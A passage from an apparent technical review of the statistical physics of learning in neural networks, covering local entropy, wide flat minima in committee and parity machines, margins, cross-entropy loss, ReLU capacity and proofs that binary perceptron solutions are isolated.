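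In this second calculation, the local entropy for infinite y is exactly the same whether or not the reference has to be a solution. The best reference is almost always a solution, because its chance of misclassifying a pattern falls exponentially towards zero as the distance shrinks. The researchers checked this with 201 weights and about 120 patterns by searching for the weight setting with the highest local entropy, without looking at its errors. The settings they found misclassified fewer than two patterns on average in almost all cases, and the measured local entropy agreed reasonably well with the theory.

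### From a weighted sum to coupled copies

The weighted sum is awkward to calculate because it contains a power of a count. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, showed how to remove the power when y is a whole number. If a reference has n solutions in its neighbourhood, n^y is the number of ways to pick y of them in order, allowing repeats. With y = 3, a reference with 5 solutions contributes 5³ = 125 triples, and a reference with 2 contributes 8. The weighted sum therefore equals the number of ways to choose one reference and y solutions around it, which is an ordinary count for a larger system of y + 1 networks.

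Scardecchia (2025) points out in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* that these copies differ from the replicas of the replica method. The y copies are real networks that solve the same patterns and stay close together, whereas the replicas are only a device for averaging a logarithm. The calculation uses both, with n replicas of the group of y copies.

For the tree committee machine with continuous weights, Baldassi and colleagues also removed the reference. They considered y copies of the machine, all solutions, with every pair at the same overlap q₁. The barycentre of the copies replaces the reference. When y is large, each copy has overlap √q₁ with the barycentre. At q₁ = 0.99, any two copies are 8.1° apart and each is 5.7° from the barycentre.

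The two set-ups are not identical. Solutions at a fixed distance from a reference can have any overlap with one another, while here the overlap between them is fixed. The 2019 paper describes the results as very similar. What it calculates is the logarithm of the volume of all such groups of y solutions, averaged over training sets and divided by Ny:

V(q₁) = ⟨ln(volume of groups of y solutions at mutual overlap q₁)⟩ / (Ny)

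Dividing by y makes large y pick out the flattest region. In the toy example, the ordinary solutions contribute (0.3 + 0.02y)/y and the crowded ones (0.1 + 0.09y)/y. At y = 100 these are 0.023 and 0.091. As y grows, the parts that come from the numbers of solutions, 0.3/y and 0.1/y, vanish, leaving the two local entropies, 0.02 and 0.09. The largest term dominates, so V(q₁) becomes the local entropy of the most crowded region, however rare that region is.

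The formula for V is the existing one for a single step of replica symmetry breaking, with the y real copies as a group. The number y replaces the group size m. The usual restriction of m to values between 0 and 1 no longer applies, because y is a number of networks. The experimenter chooses the overlap q₁ within a group, so only q₀, the overlap between groups, remains to be solved for.

Fixing q₁ is essential. In their 2015 work on the binary perceptron, Baldassi and colleagues did not find the dense regions in the standard one-step equations, even with m above 1. The regions appeared only when they fixed the distance.

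### The formula for many hidden units

The result is simplest for a tree machine with a very large number of hidden units, each of which still has many inputs. It has a geometric part and a data part:

V(q₁) = G_S + α·G_E

Only the data part involves the patterns, which enter in proportion to the load α.

**The geometric part.** With Δ = q₁ − q₀, it is

G_S = ½[1 + ln 2π + ln(1 − q₁)] + ½[q₀/(1 − q₁ + yΔ) + (1/y)·ln(1 + yΔ/(1 − q₁))]

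The first bracket gives the volume available to each copy when there are no patterns and y is large. Its last term accounts for the volume lost by keeping the copies close together. Raising q₁ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers G_S by ½ ln 10, or 1.15 per weight. The normalised local entropy is V minus this first bracket.

The second bracket depends on q₀, the overlap between copies in different groups. Without patterns, q₀ is 0 because nothing ties the groups together, and the bracket vanishes as y grows. With patterns, the groups tend to settle in similar places, and q₀ moves towards q₁.

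**The effective overlap.** As in the calculation with full symmetry breaking, the data part depends on the overlap between the hidden outputs, which for two weight vectors with overlap q is

qᵉ = 1 − (2/π)·arccos q

At q₁ = 0.99, the two weight vectors of a hidden unit are 8.1° apart and give different outputs on 8.1/180 = 4.5% of random inputs. They agree on the other 95.5%, so the effective overlap is 0.955 − 0.045 = 0.91.

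The majority vote increases the disagreement. Two large committees whose hidden outputs have overlap 0.91 give opposite answers on 13.6% of random inputs, because arccos 0.91 is about 24.5° and 24.5/180 is 0.136. If the angle between their weight vectors is ten times smaller, at 0.81°, they still disagree on 4.3%.

If a solution were chosen without regard to its neighbours, a setting 8.1° away would get each training pattern right with probability 0.864. The normalised local entropy would then be roughly α·ln 0.864, or −0.15α. At a load of α = 2 in a network of 1,000 weights, about one neighbour in e^290 would be a solution. The data part of the calculation shows how much higher this fraction is in the region where solutions are most crowded.

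**The data part.** For y copies it is

G_E = (1/y)·⟨ln ⟨H(x)^y⟩ᵤ⟩ᵥ, with x = [u√(q₁ᵉ − q₀ᵉ) + v√q₀ᵉ] / √(1 − q₁ᵉ)

As before, H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The variables u and v are also standard normal, and the angle brackets denote the average over them.

For one pattern, the sum of a copy's hidden outputs has three random parts. The first, v, reflects the pattern itself and is common to every group. The second, u, is common to the y copies in one group, and the third is different for each copy. Given u and v, each copy independently gets the pattern right with probability H(x), so all y copies in a group do so with probability H(x)^y.

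As y grows, the largest value in the average over u dominates. After rescaling u by √y, the data part becomes

G_E = ⟨max over t of {−t²/2 + ln H(at + bv)}⟩ᵥ

where a² = y(q₁ᵉ − q₀ᵉ)/(1 − q₁ᵉ) and b² = q₀ᵉ/(1 − q₁ᵉ). The variable t describes a shift of the whole group of copies, and t²/2 is the price of the shift.

At q₁ = 0.99, b is about 3.2. Suppose a is 7 and a pattern has v = 1, which puts it on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Without a shift, a copy classifies it correctly with probability H(3.2), about 0.07%, whose logarithm is −7.3. Shifting the whole group of copies by t = −0.7 changes x from 3.2 to −1.7 and raises the probability to 95.5%. Subtracting the shift's penalty of 0.24 from the new logarithm gives −0.29, instead of −7.3.

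The value of a depends on q₀. Lowering q₀ reduces the penalty on shifts, which raises G_E, but it also lowers the second bracket of G_S. The correct q₀ is the one at which V is stationary. The main text of the 2019 paper gives a shorter formula for large y that omits the second bracket of G_S and the factor y in a². The formula here follows the finite-y version in the paper's appendix.

**Three hidden units.** For K = 3 the geometric part is the same. Each hidden unit has its own u and v, the plain overlaps q₀ and q₁ replace the effective ones, and the probability of at least two correct votes replaces H(x):

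H₁H₂ + H₁H₃ + H₂H₃ − 2H₁H₂H₃

The maximum is now over three shifts at once, and the function can have several peaks, probably because any two of the three units can form a majority. Baldassi and colleagues searched for the highest peak by sampling.

### The curves for the committee machine

For three hidden units, Baldassi and colleagues plotted the normalised local entropy at loads of 0, 2, 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9, for overlaps between 0.9 and 1. All the loads except 0 are in the clustered phase, and the highest is 96% of capacity. Even at that load, the curve approaches 0 as the overlap approaches 1. At a load of 0, the curve is 0 at every overlap, since every setting of the weights is a solution.

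A curve near 0 means that in almost every arrangement of the y copies at that overlap, all the copies are solutions. Any overlap below 1 keeps the copies a nonzero distance apart, however large the network is. At q₁ = 0.95, for example, the weight vectors are 18° apart, and corresponding weights in two copies differ by about 0.32 if the weights have a typical size of 1. A curve still near 0 at such an overlap therefore indicates a wide flat minimum.

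The evidence for flatness is that the curve stays near 0 over a range of overlaps. A value near 0 at the very end of the curve is weak evidence, because almost every solution with continuous weights has one.

For many hidden units, the calculation covers loads of 0, 2, 3.2, 4.5, 7.5, 10 and 15. The last five lie in the clustered phase. Baldassi and colleagues conclude that wide flat minima exist at every finite load.

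That conclusion depends on the number of hidden units being infinite, because the capacity is then infinite too. By Monasson and Zecchina's formula, a finite machine needs about 5,800 hidden units to reach a capacity of 15. The curve for a load of 15 therefore describes machines with many thousands of hidden units, each with its own large set of inputs.

The flat regions coexist with the clusters that the standard calculation finds. In the binary perceptron, the number of best reference solutions grows more slowly than exponentially with N, although each has exponentially many other solutions around it.

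Isolated solutions and dense regions also coexist in the committee machine with binary weights. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019), in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, applied both calculations to machines with many hidden units. They found that typical solutions with binary weights were isolated, for both sign and ReLU hidden units. They found the dense regions using the weighted calculation with a large number of copies.

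### A machine without flat minima

The parity machine, a two-layer network whose output is the product of the hidden outputs instead of their majority, has no such regions.

The effect of a small rotation can be worked out by hand. When the weight vectors of each unit have overlap 0.99, the hidden outputs have overlap 0.91. In a tree the units are independent, so the products have overlap 0.91 multiplied by itself K times. The table compares how often two such machines disagree on a random input:

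| Machine, with weight vectors 8.1° apart | Overlap of the outputs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, 3 units | 0.75 | 12% |
| Parity, 101 units | 0.00007 | 50% |
| Committee, very many units | 0.73 | 13.6% |

In a large parity machine, rotating the weights by a few degrees leaves only a one-half chance of classifying each training pattern correctly. The rotated weights classify all αN patterns correctly with probability 2^(−αN), so the normalised local entropy is −α ln 2, or about −0.69α.

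Baldassi and colleagues applied the coupled-copy calculation to the parity machine and obtained −α ln 2 at every overlap and for every number of copies. The curve does not rise towards 0 as the copies get closer, so the machine has no wide flat minima, even among its rare solutions. The derivation assumes large K, and the constant cannot be exact for three units, because a neighbour 8.1° away still gets about 88% of the patterns right.

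Comparing the committee machine with the parity machine helps to explain where flat minima come from. A committee machine takes a majority vote of its hidden units, so changes in individual units largely cancel, and a pattern with a clear majority can keep its classification through many of them. A parity machine multiplies the units' outputs, and a product has no clear or narrow majority, so no pattern is more robust than another. Baldassi and colleagues attribute the flat regions to the committee machine applying a threshold to a sum.

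### How reliable the curves are

The main technical doubt is about replica symmetry breaking, because the committee machine calculation assumes that the groups of copies are related in the simplest possible way. Baldassi and colleagues expect the corrections to be tiny, since nearby solutions in a flat region should form a compact set. Checking the solution's stability or adding another step of symmetry breaking was numerically too difficult, so they instead tested the predictions by running belief propagation on finite-size networks.

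The earlier work on binary weights offers some support. There the researchers did add a step of symmetry breaking, in a slightly simpler model with infinite y, and Baldassi and colleagues reported almost indistinguishable results. But with binary weights, a negative external entropy reveals a wrong assumption, because the logarithm of a count of settings cannot be negative. With continuous weights, the logarithm is of a volume, which can be smaller than 1, so a negative value can be legitimate and an error of the same kind could go unnoticed. Zecchina and Perrupato add that symmetry breaking with infinitely many steps can play a crucial role in continuous models.

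The limit of infinite y also has a drawback. It gives the flattest region at each overlap separately, and the flattest region at q₁ = 0.95 may differ from the flattest at q₁ = 0.99. A curve that stays near 0 from q₁ = 0.99 to 0.95 shows that some region is flat at each of these overlaps. The curve for any single solution lies on or below this one.

The calculation also does not involve any learning algorithm. It shows that flat regions exist, but only experiments can determine which algorithms end up in them. The labels are random, so these curves cannot show whether flat solutions predict better.

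## Margins, loss functions and hidden units that shape the flat regions

The reweighted calculation does not show what kind of solutions the dense regions contain, or why ordinary training should reach them. Later work answered much of this for the binary perceptron, then repeated some of the calculations for the committee machine.

### Margin and robustness

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, found that the dense regions of the binary perceptron form where solutions with a large margin gather. For a sign unit with N weights, the stability of a training pattern with input x and label σ is

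Δ = σ(w · x)/√N

The stability Δ of a pattern is positive if the unit gets the pattern right. The margin κ of a solution is the smallest stability in the training set. When weights and patterns are random, Δ has a standard deviation of 1 and reaches 0.4 on only about a third of the patterns, so a margin of 0.4 is a demanding requirement.

Flipping one weight changes Δ by 2/√N. In a unit with 10,000 weights and a margin of 0.4, no choice of 19 flips can produce an error. That guarantee grows only as √N, so it covers a vanishing fraction of the weights in a large network. But random flips largely cancel. Flipping 100 of the 10,000 weights at random typically changes Δ by 0.2, and this figure depends only on the fraction of weights flipped. The table gives the chance that one pattern ends up misclassified in a very large unit:

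| Stability before the flips | 0.01% of weights flipped | 0.1% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 2.3% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.418 | almost 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0% |

A typical solution has many patterns with a stability close to 0, and some of them become misclassified no matter how few weights are flipped. In a solution with a positive margin, even the pattern with the lowest stability stays correctly classified if the fraction of flipped weights is small enough.

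The number of solutions falls as the required margin grows. On average, 2^N·H(κ)^P weight settings have margin κ on P random patterns, where H(κ) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, this average is about ten million times smaller at a margin of 0.04 than at 0. In the replica calculation for typical training sets, the number of solutions also falls exponentially with the margin, until none remain at some largest margin κmax. This largest margin shrinks as the load rises and reaches 0 at capacity.

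Solutions with larger margins are rarer but closer together. At every load Baldassi and colleagues examined, from 0.2 to 0.8, the distance between two typical solutions fell rapidly as the required margin rose.

### Counting the solutions around a typical one

To see what surrounds a high-margin solution, they used a method that Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced for disordered magnets. It draws a reference solution uniformly from all those with margin at least κ̃, then counts the solutions with any positive margin at distance d from it. The Franz-Parisi entropy is

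φ(d) = (1/N)·⟨ln n(w̃, d)⟩

where n(w̃, d) is the number of solutions that differ from the reference w̃ in a fraction d of the weights, and the angle brackets average over references and training sets.

The reweighted measure favours references that have many neighbours. Here references are chosen only by their margin, so the method does not assume any crowding found around them. A Franz-Parisi curve also describes the same kind of reference at every distance, whereas the references behind the reweighted curve change with distance.

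The calculation uses the replica method twice, once for the logarithm and once because drawing a reference uniformly introduces a division by Z, the total number of references. Of the n copies of the reference, one is the real reference and the other n − 1 contribute a factor Zⁿ⁻¹, which becomes 1/Z as n goes to zero. Another s copies represent the neighbours, each held at overlap 1 − 2d with the real reference, and letting s go to zero gives the logarithm.

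After the average over patterns, the unknowns are again overlaps between two references, between two neighbours, and between a neighbour and the other references. For patterns that the reference classifies with margin κ̃, the data part averages the logarithm of the fraction of neighbours that also classify the pattern correctly. Raising κ̃ excludes the patterns on which many neighbours would fail.

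With binary weights, a negative entropy means that no solutions exist at that distance.

### What the margin changes at a load of 0.5

For a single sign unit at a load of 0.5, or 60% of capacity, the surroundings of the reference depend on its margin as follows:

| Margin of the reference | Solutions around it |
|---|---|
| 0 | none nearby, so the reference is isolated |
| between 0 and about 0.03 | a small dense ball, then a shell with no solutions, then solutions again |
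| about 0.03 to 0.04 | solutions at every distance, but with a dip in their number outside the ball |
| about 0.04 to 0.418 | numbers that rise steadily out to a large distance |

The last row describes the dense regions. When the reference has a margin below 0.04, the dip marks the size of the ball around it. Above 0.04 there is no dip, so the ball has no characteristic size. Around a reference with the largest margin at this load, about 0.418, the number of solutions rises until they differ from the reference in 28.5% of the weights, which is the typical distance between a maximum-margin solution and an ordinary one.

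At short distances, the curve for any positive margin almost coincides with the count of all weight settings. The logarithm of the number of solutions, per weight, is therefore nearly what it would be if every neighbour were a solution. Larger margins give higher curves at all distances up to 28.5%.

Typical solutions with the same margin are isolated from each other, but a solution with margin 0.3 has exponentially many solutions with smaller margins around it. Baldassi and colleagues therefore describe a dense region as a union of isolated high-margin solutions, each surrounded by solutions with smaller and smaller margins. Zecchina and Perrupato call the high-margin solutions the roots of subclusters in a nested structure.

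Baldassi and colleagues tested whether maximum-margin solutions lie in the densest regions of solutions or only in fairly dense ones. They compared them with the solutions found by focusing belief propagation, an algorithm that steers towards the densest region, on ten training sets with 2,001 weights and 1,000 patterns. The local entropy was only slightly higher around the algorithm's solutions than around the maximum-margin ones, so the two kinds of solution are similar but not identical.

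The curves assume replica symmetry. Baldassi and colleagues checked this by allowing one step of symmetry breaking for the neighbours, and found only the symmetric solution. The check is weaker at short distances, where numerical problems kept them from trying many starting points.

### The load at which the regions break up

The largest available margin falls as the load rises, and at a load of about 0.729 it reaches the value below which the surrounding region has a definite size. The entropy curve for the maximum-margin reference still rises steadily at a load of 0.727, but at 0.729 it begins to flatten at a short distance from the reference. At higher loads the curve dips there, and at still higher loads the entropy in the dip becomes negative, leaving the reference in a ball surrounded by an empty shell.

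This is the break-up load, also called the local entropy transition. The reweighted calculation gives about 0.77. The Franz-Parisi calculation gives a lower value, mainly because it considers only typical maximum-margin solutions, which are not quite the densest. Baldassi and colleagues recommend the Franz-Parisi calculation as an easier way to estimate the load, and they found that the two methods also roughly agree for a single unit that learns from a teacher.

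The break-up load matters because algorithms seem to stop finding solutions there. On this account, the solutions above it are isolated points or lie in small, separate balls, and no efficient method is known to find them. There are still exponentially many solutions up to capacity, so the difficulty would come from how they are arranged.

Zecchina and Perrupato propose a more specific version of the conjecture, in which the break-up creates an overlap gap. Any two solutions are then either close together or far apart, never in between. Hardness results for other random problems often rely on such a gap, because an algorithm whose output changes gradually with its data cannot cross it.

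The evidence for the conjecture is mostly numerical. The lower estimate, 0.73, cannot be a strict limit, because one of the simple algorithms known in 2015 reached 0.75. The higher estimate, 0.77, has not been contradicted so far. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the limit for algorithms coincides with the disappearance of the rare connected structures.

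### The same calculation for committee machines

The margin figures so far are all for a single layer. In the supplement to the 2021 paper, Baldassi and colleagues repeated the Franz-Parisi calculation for tree committee machines with weights of ±1 and either sign or ReLU hidden units, in the limit of many hidden units with many inputs each. The ReLU machine needs second-layer weights of both signs, half +1 and half −1, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

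In a committee machine, the margin is defined at the output unit. With K sign units in the hidden layer, it is the number of units voting for the correct label minus the number voting against it, divided by √K. With 101 units, a margin of 0.4 therefore requires a lead of at least five votes.

The committee machines show the same sequence of curves as the single unit. For maximum-margin references, the curve rises steadily at low loads and develops a dip once the load reaches a specific value, which is much lower for sign units than for ReLUs. The last column of the table gives the share of random inputs whose output changes when 1% of the weights flip at random, calculated from the formulas for the effective overlap.

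| Network with weights of ±1 | Break-up load | Capacity | Break-up as share of capacity | Outputs changed by 1% of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign unit | 0.729 | 0.833 | 88% | 6.4% |
| Tree, many sign units | 0.558 | 0.947 | 59% | 16.3% |
| Tree, many ReLUs | 0.773 | 0.904 | 86% | 7.6% |

The last column suggests why sign units do badly. When a unit's input sum is close to 0, a tiny change in the weights can reverse a sign unit's whole vote but changes a ReLU's output only slightly. A committee of sign units can store more patterns than a single unit, but its dense regions break up sooner.

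The value of 0.558 may be too low. The 2021 paper compares the two ways of finding the break-up load only for single-layer networks, and in a committee of sign units the maximum-margin solutions may be further from the densest ones.

Baldassi and colleagues also trained deeper networks with binary weights on image data, where no calculation is possible. One network, with two hidden layers of 101 units, learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Another, with three layers of 501 units, learned to classify small photographs. The team started each network from 15 to 20 random settings and matched up the hidden units before comparing the results.

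The solutions were far apart even at the largest training sets that the networks could fit without error, 1,521 digits and 8,643 photographs. When the researchers flipped random weights in these solutions, the training error rose gradually, as is typical of flat minima. The networks thus had many non-isolated solutions up to the point where training began to fail, though the experiments did not test whether high margins explain them.

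### Binary against continuous weights

With continuous weights, a single sign unit has a convex set of solutions, so the set cannot break up. To get a comparable problem, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, studied perceptrons with a negative margin. Requiring Δ ≥ −0.5, for example, allows a pattern to lie somewhat on the wrong side of the boundary.

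Each pattern excludes part of the sphere on which the weight vector lies. If the margin is zero or positive, the excluded part is at least a hemisphere, and what remains is convex. If the margin is negative, the excluded part is a smaller cap, and a point halfway between two acceptable weight vectors can fall inside it. The solutions then do not form a convex set, even though the model has a single layer and continuous weights.

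The team ran the Franz-Parisi calculation on this model and on its counterpart with weights of ±1. In both models, reference solutions with a larger margin than the problem requires have more solutions around them, and those with the maximum margin have the most at short distances. Typical solutions are isolated when the weights are binary, but with continuous weights they have a volume of other solutions around them at any distance, at every load up to capacity.

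Both models have a break-up load, but the training methods tested passed it only in the continuous model. In binary networks with 1,000 weights, focusing belief propagation and two other methods failed to pass it at a range of negative margins, and focusing belief propagation stopped almost exactly there. In the continuous model, both focusing belief propagation and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small random batches, went past the break-up load and seemed able to find solutions up to capacity. The exact capacity is uncertain because the one-step calculation gives only an upper bound.

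In the continuous model, the break-up does change the solutions SGD finds, which begin to fall in separate basins. The team used SGD to find solutions at a margin of −0.5 with 2,000 weights, then measured the training error along the shortest path on the sphere between pairs of solutions. At low loads the path was almost free of errors, but an error barrier appeared near a load of 4.2, the calculated break-up load. The point in the middle of three solutions had fewer errors than most of the area around it at low loads, but its error was high at higher loads.

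The experiment could not exclude the possibility that a curved path without errors connects the solutions. The calculated break-up load is imprecise for very negative margins, because replica symmetry is a poor approximation for the maximum-margin references.

For committee machines, the comparison suggests that a break-up load is a sign of trouble mainly when weights are binary. The 2023 paper reports similar analytical findings for the tree committee machine, where the hidden layer rather than a negative margin makes the problem non-convex, but it gives no break-up load for continuous weights. It also does not show that algorithms can reach capacity with continuous weights, and gradient descent on ReLU trees with such weights reached only loads clearly below capacity.

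### How the cross-entropy loss leads to dense regions

Large classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss rather than to find high margins or high local entropy directly. This loss decreases smoothly as a pattern moves to the correct side of the decision boundary. Baldassi and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for a single layer of binary weights, minimising it leads to the dense regions.

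For a pattern with stability Δ, the loss is

f(Δ) = (1/2γ)·ln(1 + e^(−2γΔ))

The parameter γ sets how quickly the loss dies away once the pattern is right:

| Stability Δ | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.000005 | 0 |

At γ = 1, a pattern that is barely classified correctly has almost as high a loss as one that is slightly misclassified, so minimising the loss favours larger stabilities. In a network with continuous weights, lengthening the weight vector has the same effect as raising γ, and training changes both together. Binary weights have a fixed length, so γ has to appear explicitly in the loss.

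The calculation first finds the settings that minimise the cross-entropy and counts how many patterns they misclassify. Up to fairly high loads, the error rate is effectively zero in any network of practical size. A Franz-Parisi calculation then counts the error-free settings around a reference, which here is a minimum of the cross-entropy instead of a solution with a chosen margin.

At a load of 0.4, the curves for γ = 1 and γ = 2 nearly reach the upper limit at short distances, so almost all neighbours are solutions. The curve for γ = 2 is slightly higher. At a load of 0.6, the curve for γ = 1 has a gap at short distances, which means that the minimum is isolated from error-free settings. At γ = 3, the gap is gone and the minimum lies in a dense region.

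A larger γ is not always better, because as γ goes to infinity the loss becomes max(−Δ, 0), which is zero for every correctly classified pattern, however small its margin. All solutions then have the same loss, so a typical minimum is a typical solution, and typical solutions are isolated. This is why the limiting curve at a load of 0.4 has a gap at short distances.

Between these extremes, a broad range of γ values works well. At a load of 0.4 and a distance of 2% of the weights, the normalised local entropy peaks at about −0.0012 for γ between 3.5 and 5. In a network with 1,000 weights, that means about 30% of the settings 20 flips away are solutions. In the limit of infinite γ, the entropy is −0.054, which means only about one setting in 3 × 10²³ is a solution. At a distance of 0.5%, numerical problems stopped the calculation before it reached the best γ.

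This suggests starting training with a small γ, so that the loss is smooth and favours secure patterns, and raising it slowly. Baldassi and colleagues expect such a search to enter a dense region at intermediate γ and stay there when γ becomes large. As a check, they used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time. It got stuck with many errors when it minimised the number of errors, but with the cross-entropy it succeeded up to fairly high loads and did only slightly worse than a similar search that used local entropy directly.

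*Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) independently supports the contrast between the two losses. It examines whether a sampling method related to diffusion models can draw weight settings from a given distribution. For the binary perceptron, the method always fails on the uniform distribution over solutions. It can succeed on a distribution in which a setting's probability depends on its cross-entropy, but this distribution does not require every pattern to be classified correctly. Whether a samplable distribution over exact solutions exists remains open.

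The 2023 comparison of perceptrons includes a similar calculation for continuous weights, also in a single-layer network. At a margin of −0.5, a load of 3 and γ = 5, the predicted local entropy around a cross-entropy minimum agreed closely with measurements on networks of 1,000 weights trained by SGD.

There is less evidence for committee machines. Baldassi and colleagues state that the cross-entropy calculation extends straightforwardly to two-layer networks with binary weights, but they show no curves for these networks. For two-layer networks with continuous weights, they trained networks and measured the flatness of the solutions instead of doing the calculation.

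### ReLU hidden units

Most modern networks use ReLUs rather than sign units. *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* compares the two in the tree committee machine with many hidden units, so its results apply to two-layer networks.

**Capacity.** With weights of ±1, the ReLU machine stores slightly fewer patterns than the sign-unit machine. With continuous weights, a simple formula shows why the ReLU capacity stays finite as units are added and the sign-unit capacity does not. Under replica symmetry the capacity is

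αc = 2 × (mean squared slope of the unit)/(variance of its output)

for inputs that follow a standard normal distribution. A ReLU has slope 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest, so the mean squared slope is ½. The variance of its output is ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341, which gives 2.93. For a linear unit both quantities are 1, and the formula gives 2, the capacity of a single sign unit. A sign unit jumps at 0, so its squared slope has no finite mean and the formula diverges.

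Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, turned this into a general condition on the slope and found that one step of replica symmetry breaking leaves the condition unchanged. Their work also exposed an error in the ReLU paper, which had first given a one-step capacity of 2.92 because the numerical solver had converged to the replica-symmetric solution. The corrected value is 2.664.

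Published values differ for the load at which replica symmetry first fails for ReLUs. The 2019 paper gives 0.615, and the later calculation by Annesi and colleagues gives 1.721. Both values are well below capacity and below the corresponding load for sign units, which the 2019 paper quotes as 2.99.

Gradient descent also falls short of capacity in a fully connected machine with ReLUs. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) reports that the training loss rises suddenly at about 2.5 patterns per weight, significantly below the calculated one-step capacity. The paper attributes this to local minima that trap gradient descent, since the calculation predicts that symmetry breaks down above a load of only about 0.90.

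Typical solutions with binary weights are isolated for both kinds of unit, but at a load of 0.6 the nearest other solution is closer for ReLUs. With both binary and continuous weights, ReLUs have a higher normalised local entropy when the coupled copies are close together and the load is low enough, so their flat regions are flatter.

Above a certain load the order reverses. The 2019 paper argues that the ReLU machine runs out of solutions at a lower load, so its dense regions should disappear at a lower load too. That argument is convincing for continuous weights, where the ReLU machine has finite capacity and the sign machine does not. For binary weights it fits poorly with the 2021 break-up loads, which are higher for ReLUs (0.773) than for sign units (0.558). The two calculations select their references differently, one by density and the other by margin, and nobody has reconciled them.

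**Robustness.** To test whether flatter regions bring practical benefits, the researchers simulated two machines with binary weights and about 1,000 inputs, one with 32 ReLUs and the other with 33 sign units. At a load of 0.4, they trained 20 coupled copies of each machine by simulated annealing until every copy was a solution and the average overlap between copies was 0.85. They repeated this for 20 training sets.

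In typical solutions, the most common stability of the training patterns is 0. In the dense regions, the distribution of stabilities peaks away from 0 for both kinds of unit, which agrees with the margin account. Simulations closely matched the calculated distributions, even though the networks were small. The ReLU peak is nearer to 0 but narrower, and the two outputs have different scales, so the distributions alone are not enough to determine which machine is more robust.

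To measure robustness, the team took the reference configuration at the centre of each group of copies, flipped a random fraction of the entries in a training pattern, and recorded how often the network then misclassified it. They repeated this 50 times per pattern. Networks with ReLUs made fewer errors than networks with sign units, and the central configuration made fewer than the individual copies around it.

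This noise test also measures flatness. In a tree with binary weights and inputs, flipping an input entry has the same effect on that pattern as flipping the weight it multiplies. The average error under random input flips therefore equals the average training error under random weight flips, which is the local energy. This doesn't hold in a fully connected machine, because each input entry feeds every hidden unit, but preliminary tests on fully connected machines gave qualitatively the same results.

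## What mathematicians have proved about isolated and clustered solutions

Replica calculations predict, but do not prove, that typical solutions with binary weights are isolated, and that rare dense regions of solutions exist and break up at a certain load. Mathematicians have since proved parts of these predictions, but almost entirely for the binary perceptron, a single sign unit with weights of ±1. None of the theorems described here covers a committee machine.

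Many of the results were first proved for an easier variant, the symmetric binary perceptron. It has no labels, and a solution must satisfy |w · x|/√N ≤ κ for every pattern, so if w is a solution, −w is too. This symmetry makes the average number of solutions representative of typical training sets, so the capacity is the load at which the average falls below one. For κ = 1, a random weight setting satisfies a pattern with probability 0.683, which gives a capacity of 1.82. The same calculation for the ordinary perceptron gives 1, above the true value of 0.833. Krauth and Mézard predicted that value in 1989, and the proof was completed only in 2026, when the last numerical conditions were checked.

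### Typical solutions are isolated

Proofs of isolation usually start by picking a weight setting at random, drawing patterns that it satisfies, and counting the other solutions near it. The harder step is to show that this planted solution resembles a typical solution for ordinary data, which is true if the number of solutions is rarely far below its average. Perkins and Xu proved isolation for the symmetric perceptron in this way, and Abbe, Li and Sly did so by a related route. The planting method fails for the ordinary perceptron, where the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average.

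In October 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* proved that almost all solutions are isolated in both versions, at every load and margin. With probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips. The inputs may have any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the constants c and δ depend on that distribution, the load and the constraint.

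The difficulty is that the share of non-isolated solutions has the total number of solutions, Z, in its denominator, and Z depends on the same patterns as everything else. The proof gets round this by making the number of patterns random, with a Poisson distribution. Patterns that rule out different sets of weight settings then occur independently. Suppose w is a solution. Each further pattern can only remove solutions, which makes a neighbour w′ less likely to survive and makes 1/Z larger. Because the two effects are negatively correlated, the proof can bound them separately, and Z drops out:

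expected share of non-isolated solutions ≤ 3√P · max over w of Σ e^(−PΔ/2)

The sum runs over all settings w′ within δN flips of w, and Δ is the probability that a random pattern accepts exactly one of the two. Δ is at least a constant times the square root of the fraction of weights in which w and w′ differ. With this bound, the rough count of flips that explains isolation can be made rigorous. The AI model GPT-6 suggested the Poisson step, and the two mathematicians checked it and wrote the proof.

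The bound e^(−c√N) is probably of the right order. For any solution, about √N patterns lie so close to the decision boundary that a single flip has a fair chance of misclassifying each one. Solutions with exponentially many others within δN flips are rarer still, making up an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. This agrees with the replica prediction for dense regions.

### A connected cluster at low load

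Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that a large cluster exists alongside the isolated solutions when the load is low enough. Two solutions belong to the same cluster if you can get from one to the other by flipping one weight at a time, with a solution at every step. In the symmetric perceptron, the cluster's diameter is N, the number of weights, so it contains two solutions that differ in every weight. In the ordinary perceptron, the diameter is at least (1 − ε)N for any chosen ε, at a load that depends on ε.

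An algorithm that takes about N² steps finds solutions in this cluster. For the ordinary perceptron with all labels +1, it sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in successively smaller blocks. In each round it selects the patterns with the lowest stability and gives each weight in the block the sign that most of those patterns have at that input. With m patterns selected, each weight adds about √(2/(πm)) on average to a selected pattern's weighted sum. A block of √(2πmN) weights therefore adds about 2√N, which raises the pattern's stability by about 2. Few patterns still have too low a stability after each round, so the next block can be smaller.

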